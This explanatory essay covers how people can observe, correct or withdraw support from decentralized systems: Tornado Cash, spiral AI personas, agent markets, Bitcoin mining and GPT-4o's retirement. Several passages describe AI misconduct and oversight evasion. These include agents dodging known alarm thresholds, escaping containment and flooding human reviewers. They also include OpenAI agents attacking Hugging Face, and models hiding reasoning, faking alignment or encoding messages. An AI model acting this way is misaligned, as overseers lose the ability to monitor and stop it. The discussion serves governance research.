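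Anyone can observe Tornado Cash transactions, but not which deposit belongs to which withdrawal, and the police usually want to know that. Nobody can question or correct the contracts that do the mixing. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker gained full control of the votes in the Tornado Cash DAO in May 2023. The price of its token fell by 40%, and the attacker took some tokens before giving up control. But even with every vote, the attacker couldn't have changed the mixing contracts. Stopping them is possible only in principle. Ethereum's computers add transactions in batches called blocks, and if most of the people who check these blocks refused any that contained a Tornado Cash transaction, nobody could use the contracts.

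A user can read everything a spiral persona writes to them, question it, rewrite its saved file and close the chat. The company that runs the model can change or retire it for all its customers at once. No one has either kind of control over all spiral personas, because a user can move a saved file to another company's model or run an openly available model at home.

The operator of a group of AI agents normally holds all four powers, but has to use them in time. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but didn't stop them in time. If the agents belong to many operators, each operator can stop its own agents, but perhaps nobody can observe or stop the whole group.

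### Rules for a market of AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to oversee agents that belong to different owners. It focuses on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any task people routinely do. Developers have designed most safety methods for a single system, but general ability might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writing a financial report uses a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A network like this could gain abilities gradually, without anyone noticing when it became generally capable.

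One proposal is for such agents to trade their services in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation.

To help overseers observe the market, every agent would have a secure digital identity linked to its legal owner, and so would any agents it created. A log that nobody could secretly alter would record transactions and decisions. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that had begun to cooperate unusually closely or had suddenly become better at solving problems. Some alarm thresholds would be secret, because an agent could otherwise avoid an alarm set at 1,000 transactions a minute by stopping at 999.

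Charges would correct some of the agents' behaviour. Suppose one of many agents sharing a database keeps adding text that is 95% the same as what is already there. It would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for the others, while an agent that added something new would pay little. Agents would have to deposit money before taking on risky work, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

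To stop trouble from spreading, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the circuit breaker from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A sudden jump in transactions might trigger a higher price for each further transaction, then limits on one group of agents, and finally a pause in all nonessential activity. Delegation makes this harder. Suppose an agent that arranges hospital transport has asked three others to book drivers. If an overseer stops only the first agent, the other three may keep booking drivers for patients whose appointments nobody is tracking any more. The overseer therefore has to know about every task an agent has passed on, and needs a safe way to restart the work after a false alarm.

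The case for several layers is that one may catch what another misses. If each of the four layers missed one dangerous event in ten, and their failures were unrelated, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If the same tricks fooled all four, they would still miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues' argument requires unrelated failures, but these may be hard to achieve. The agents, the AI overseers and the AI judges that check their work could all run on the same few companies' models and share the same weaknesses.

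Keeping the market separate from the outside world is also difficult. Its services are worth buying only if they affect something outside, and every opening that allows this could also let agents escape. Human approval of important actions would help, but a capable group of agents could send reviewers more requests than they could read. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless buyers paid extra for a certificate of safety. Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in a much simpler enclosure with no rival operators.

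Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents might nonetheless be easier to govern than a single very capable AI. Overseers would regulate exchanges between agents, which they can see, and would depend less on understanding what happens inside a model. This is an advantage if the overseers can make sense of the exchanges.

### Reading the messages and asking the members

There is some reason to think investigators can understand such a system. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in programs, robots and chemicals. Researchers in this field usually have to choose between systems they can understand and systems that do anything complicated. Each cell in a simple grid program follows a rule that fits in a small table, so anyone can predict what it will do next, but one cell can't do much. A language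 model can do far more, but is much harder to understand. But when many language models work together as agents, they write to one another in ordinary language, so an investigator can read their messages and files and ask them why they acted as they did.

Najarro and colleagues describe a simulated society called TerraLingua, in which agents have limited resources and lifespans. An agent's knowledge survives only if the agent tells others or leaves something behind. An AI observer called the AI Anthropologist reconstructs the society's history from its logs and the objects the agents have made.

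The agents' answers can still mislead. A model may give a reason that played no part in what it did, or say what the questioner seems to want to hear. It may also hide its reasoning, or pretend to share its developers' aims during training. Najarro and colleagues accept all of this. They cite recent evidence that models have some ability to report on their own internal states, but say this ability is limited and depends on the context.

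Even honest members may be unable to explain what their group did. Suppose ten agents design parts of a bridge, and each cuts its own safety margin by 5% because it assumes the others have kept theirs. If these cuts multiply, the bridge keeps only about 60% of the intended margin. Every agent can truthfully explain its own cut, but none of them knows why the bridge is unsafe, so someone has to put the ten accounts together to find out.

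Reading everything may also take too long. At one minute each, the 70,000 or so messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would take one person nearly 1,200 hours, or 29 working weeks. Investigators therefore need another model to sort and summarise the messages, and must then check its work. The messages will not always be in plain language either. Some spiral personas encoded theirs, and agents that expect penalties for what they write have a reason to write something else.

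Najarro and colleagues recommend comparing evidence such as what the agents do and say, the traces they leave, and the activity inside the models. Their most useful suggestion is to change the record and run the system again. Suppose an agent says it chose a supplier because of a memo about prices. An investigator can delete the memo from the agent's files and repeat the decision fifty times. If the agent chooses the same supplier as often without the memo as with it, the memo probably wasn't the reason. A court can't test a human witness this way. The method works less well when the original events involved people or other companies' systems, since the investigator can't rerun those.

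### What each system needs to keep going

People who can't correct or stop a system may still be able to stop supporting it by withdrawing the attention, labour, money, machines or legal recognition it needs to continue.

| | Corporation | Spiral personas | Tornado Cash | Population of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosts** | Staff who follow its policies and teach them to newcomers | Users who post seeds, and models that respond to them | Users whose deposits help to hide one another's | Agents that act on messages and pass them on |
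| **Labour** | Employees and contractors | Users who copy, post and run forums | None for the mixing contracts, some for the websites | Staff who set tasks and maintain the software |
| **Money** | Customers, lenders and shareholders | Subscriptions and the AI companies' own spending | Transaction fees that users pay | The operator's budget, or the agents' own earnings |
| **Machines** | Premises, equipment and computers | AI companies' and forums' computers, or a user's own | Ethereum's computers | Data centres, usually the operator's or a supplier's |
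| **Legal recognition** | Essential for contracts and property in its own name | None needed | None needed to run, but sanctions can deter users | None of their own, but the operator needs it |

The table suggests where withdrawal might work. A strike can close a factory, but it wouldn't affect the mixing contracts, which need no workers. Withdrawal is also less likely to work if someone else would supply what people withdraw. A company that loses one bank can usually find another, but if the state removes it from the register, no private body can restore its legal status.

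### Why one person's exit changes little

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Managers can learn what is wrong from complaints, but complaining takes more effort than leaving, and they may ignore it.

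Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The railways could survive without their fares because the state covered the losses. The same could happen in a forum devoted to spiral personas if members who begin to have doubts leave and only the convinced remain.

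A person who leaves on their own usually loses something definite and changes very little. An employee who resigns over a dangerous policy loses a salary, and the company hires somebody else. If all the employees resigned together, the company might have to change the policy, but each of them would do better to keep the job and let the others resign. Economists call this a collective action problem. People can sometimes solve it by agreeing to act only if enough others do, which is one reason unions hold a ballot before a strike.

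The effect of leaving Tornado Cash is easy to calculate. If a thousand people have each put the same amount into a pool, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person. If one of them leaves, the chance rises to one in 999, a difference nobody will notice. If 990 leave, it rises to one in ten, and the remaining users have good reason to leave too.

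### How many have to refuse?

For an idea that spreads from host to host, a simple model gives a threshold. Suppose each host recruits R others and then loses interest, and that a share q of hosts refuses to pass the idea on. Then:

hosts in the next round = R(1 − q) × hosts in this round

If each host would recruit R others when nobody refuses, and a fraction q refuse, the idea dies out when R(1 − q) is below 1. When R is 3, more than two thirds have to refuse. If half refuse, R(1 − q) is 1.5, so 100 hosts recruit 150, who recruit 225. If 70% refuse, it is 0.9, so 100 hosts recruit 90, who recruit 81. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how many people need a vaccine. The short warning that stopped the mind viruses in an experiment was an easy way to raise q among AI agents.

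Stored content changes the result. If old posts and saved files bring in s new hosts every round, the number no longer falls to zero. It settles at:

s / (1 − R(1 − q))

With s = 10 and R(1 − q) = 0.5, this is 10/0.5, or 20. Starting from 100, the number of hosts falls to 60, 40, 30, 25 and so on towards 20. From there, persuading more people to refuse has a limited effect. To get from 20 hosts to 10, people would have to end all recruitment by existing hosts or remove enough of the stored content to halve s.

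The model treats all hosts as equally active, which is rarely true. Suppose that out of every 100 hosts, 10 recruit 21 people each and the other 90 recruit one each. The average is still three. If the 90 less active hosts refuse, the idea continues to grow, because the other 10 recruit 210 people between them. If only the 10 active hosts refuse, the next round has 90 hosts and the idea slowly dies out. Refusal by the most active 10% can therefore achieve more than refusal by the other 90%.

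### Bitcoin without China

The largest measured withdrawal of machines from software that no one owns happened to Bitcoin in 2021. Bitcoin's computers, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions and earn new bitcoins when they succeed. On 21 May, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining, and provincial governments closed the mines over the next few weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July.

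Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July. The network slowed for a while but never stopped, and its computing power was back near its old level by December.

Two features of the software helped. First, it adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks so that blocks keep appearing roughly every ten minutes, however many computers take part. On 3 July the difficulty fell by about 28%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history. Second, the total reward doesn't depend on the number of miners, so when some left, the others earned more and had a reason to stay and expand. A firm with 1% of the world's mining power before the ban had about 2% after half of that power disappeared, and so earned about twice as many bitcoins from the same machines.

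Much of the equipment moved to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan. Some miners also seem to have carried on in China, since the Cambridge researchers estimated that its share of mining was back at about a fifth from September. These figures are approximate because the researchers located miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The ban removed most visible mining from China, at least for a time, and if that was the government's aim, it largely worked. Stopping Bitcoin would have required every country with cheap electricity to join the ban.

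### Tornado Cash under sanctions

The sanctions on Tornado Cash reduced its use but did not shut down the machines that ran it. Brownworth and colleagues, in their study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured its activity from January 2020 to December 2023. After the Treasury announced the sanctions in August 2022, average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. The main websites went offline and some exchanges blocked transactions from the sanctioned addresses, so ordinary users lost the easiest ways to reach the contracts.

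But a mixer needs deposits that stay in the pool as well as frequent transactions. Many users withdrew their money just after the announcement, but the totals gradually recovered. In every pool except the largest, which took deposits of 100 ETH (Ethereum's currency), the contracts held more on average after the sanctions than before. The earlier average includes 2020, when the service was new, but the totals also came close to or passed their previous peaks. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the core function survived.

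That seems a little generous to Tornado Cash. Privacy depends on how many different people use a pool, and one person can make many deposits. The number of new addresses fell sharply and stayed low. The pool for the largest deposits, which would be the most useful for laundering large sums, shrank. The sanctions probably made Tornado Cash worse at hiding money, including for lawful users. It is hard to say how much of the fall in use they caused, because all the pools the researchers compared were under sanctions and cryptocurrency prices had already fallen a long way in 2022.

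The study also examined Ethereum's builders, who assemble most of the blocks, and its proposers, who are chosen at random to pick a block to add to the chain. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) explains that users, builders and proposers can each affect how freely people can use a blockchain. Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation with the sanctions weakened with distance from the transaction, with users changing their behaviour most, followed by builders and then proposers. The share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the announcement.

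Some builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions even though blocks with them tended to carry lower fees, so money doesn't explain their choice. The researchers suggest that some had philosophical reasons and others doubted that the sanctions applied to builders. When a federal court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders stopped including the transactions. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still contained them.

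The researchers take this as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, but a user needs only one willing builder whose block a proposer will accept. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if nine blocks in ten excluded Tornado Cash transactions, a user would wait two minutes on average instead of 12 seconds. Builders who refuse these transactions have little effect unless almost all builders do the same, or the people who check blocks also start rejecting those that other builders make.

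### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o without anyone else's agreement. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* connects most of the spiral personas with this model. OpenAI first withdrew it in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers after users protested. In Hirschman's terms, voice worked then, but it didn't work after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose the model every day, which it estimated at about 100,000 people.

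The evidence that the personas declined comes from remarks on internet forums. Someone who had tracked a set of cases checked them again in December 2025 and found only about half still active. The final retirement can't have caused that decline, since OpenAI announced it a month later and carried it out a month after that. The earlier interruption, in August, may have contributed, but some users would probably have lost interest anyway. We can't tell whether half is a lot without knowing how many accounts devoted to some other new hobby go quiet over the same period.

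A moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI also thought such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, but hadn't counted them. Others said few new cases had appeared since GPT-4o went away. Some had seen users move their companions to Anthropic's Claude models, and Lopez had already found that most large models could sustain a persona once it existed.

GPT-4o may have started most of the cases, while other models could only keep them going. If so, retiring it would cut the supply of new personas and leave many of the old ones, which would be consistent with these reports. To test this, somebody would have to count new cases each week from early 2025 onwards and see whether the number fell in August, in February or steadily throughout. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

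### Who bears the cost?

Ending a system can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In June 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies. Nearly all of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had to find other jobs, though most had never worked on Enron's account. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

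The people who used GPT-4o lost something too. According to Fortune, they said that its replacement, GPT-5.2, wasn't on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discourage the kind of relationship they had formed. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Some of these users may be better off without it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports cases that ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. OpenAI gave users a few weeks' notice, but a company that knows some customers depend on a product in this way can at least give them more time and help them find support.

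It may also be possible to keep an AI persona without running it. Lopez offers to archive personas for people who realise that their relationship with an AI is unhealthy but still care about the persona. If she can get the money, she might run some of them together in a community. A private archive keeps a persona available without recruiting anyone, but a public one would add to the stored content that brings in new hosts.

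### Who may decide?

Anyone may stop using a system if they keep their promises to others. A customer can cancel a subscription and a programmer can stop maintaining a website without asking the other users. Suppliers have a weaker claim to act without consulting users, because more people depend on them. OpenAI had a legal right to retire its own model, but the users who protested in August 2025 had good reason to expect the company to listen to their objections.

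Preventing other people from using a system needs even more justification. A court or legislature can provide it by hearing the people who would lose access, giving reasons and allowing an appeal. Private companies sometimes have similar power without these procedures. Twelve builders produced about 79% of the Ethereum blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied. If they and the remaining builders agreed to exclude one person's payments, that person would lose access to the network without a court hearing.

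Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger in their own proposal. Their market needs a central register and a way to pause trading, and whoever controls these could use them against competitors or critics. They call for several independent overseers, but leave open how to keep those overseers honest.

One way to limit the danger is to make it easier for an overseer to pause a system than to stop it for good. An overseer who sees hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers can't wait for a hearing, and a false alarm that lasts an hour does little harm. The pause could end automatically after three days unless a court or regulator extended it after hearing from the operator and the people who depended on the agents. This wouldn't work for a system that can't safely restart. The operator of such a system should have to explain before launch who could stop it and what would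 then happen to the people relying on it.
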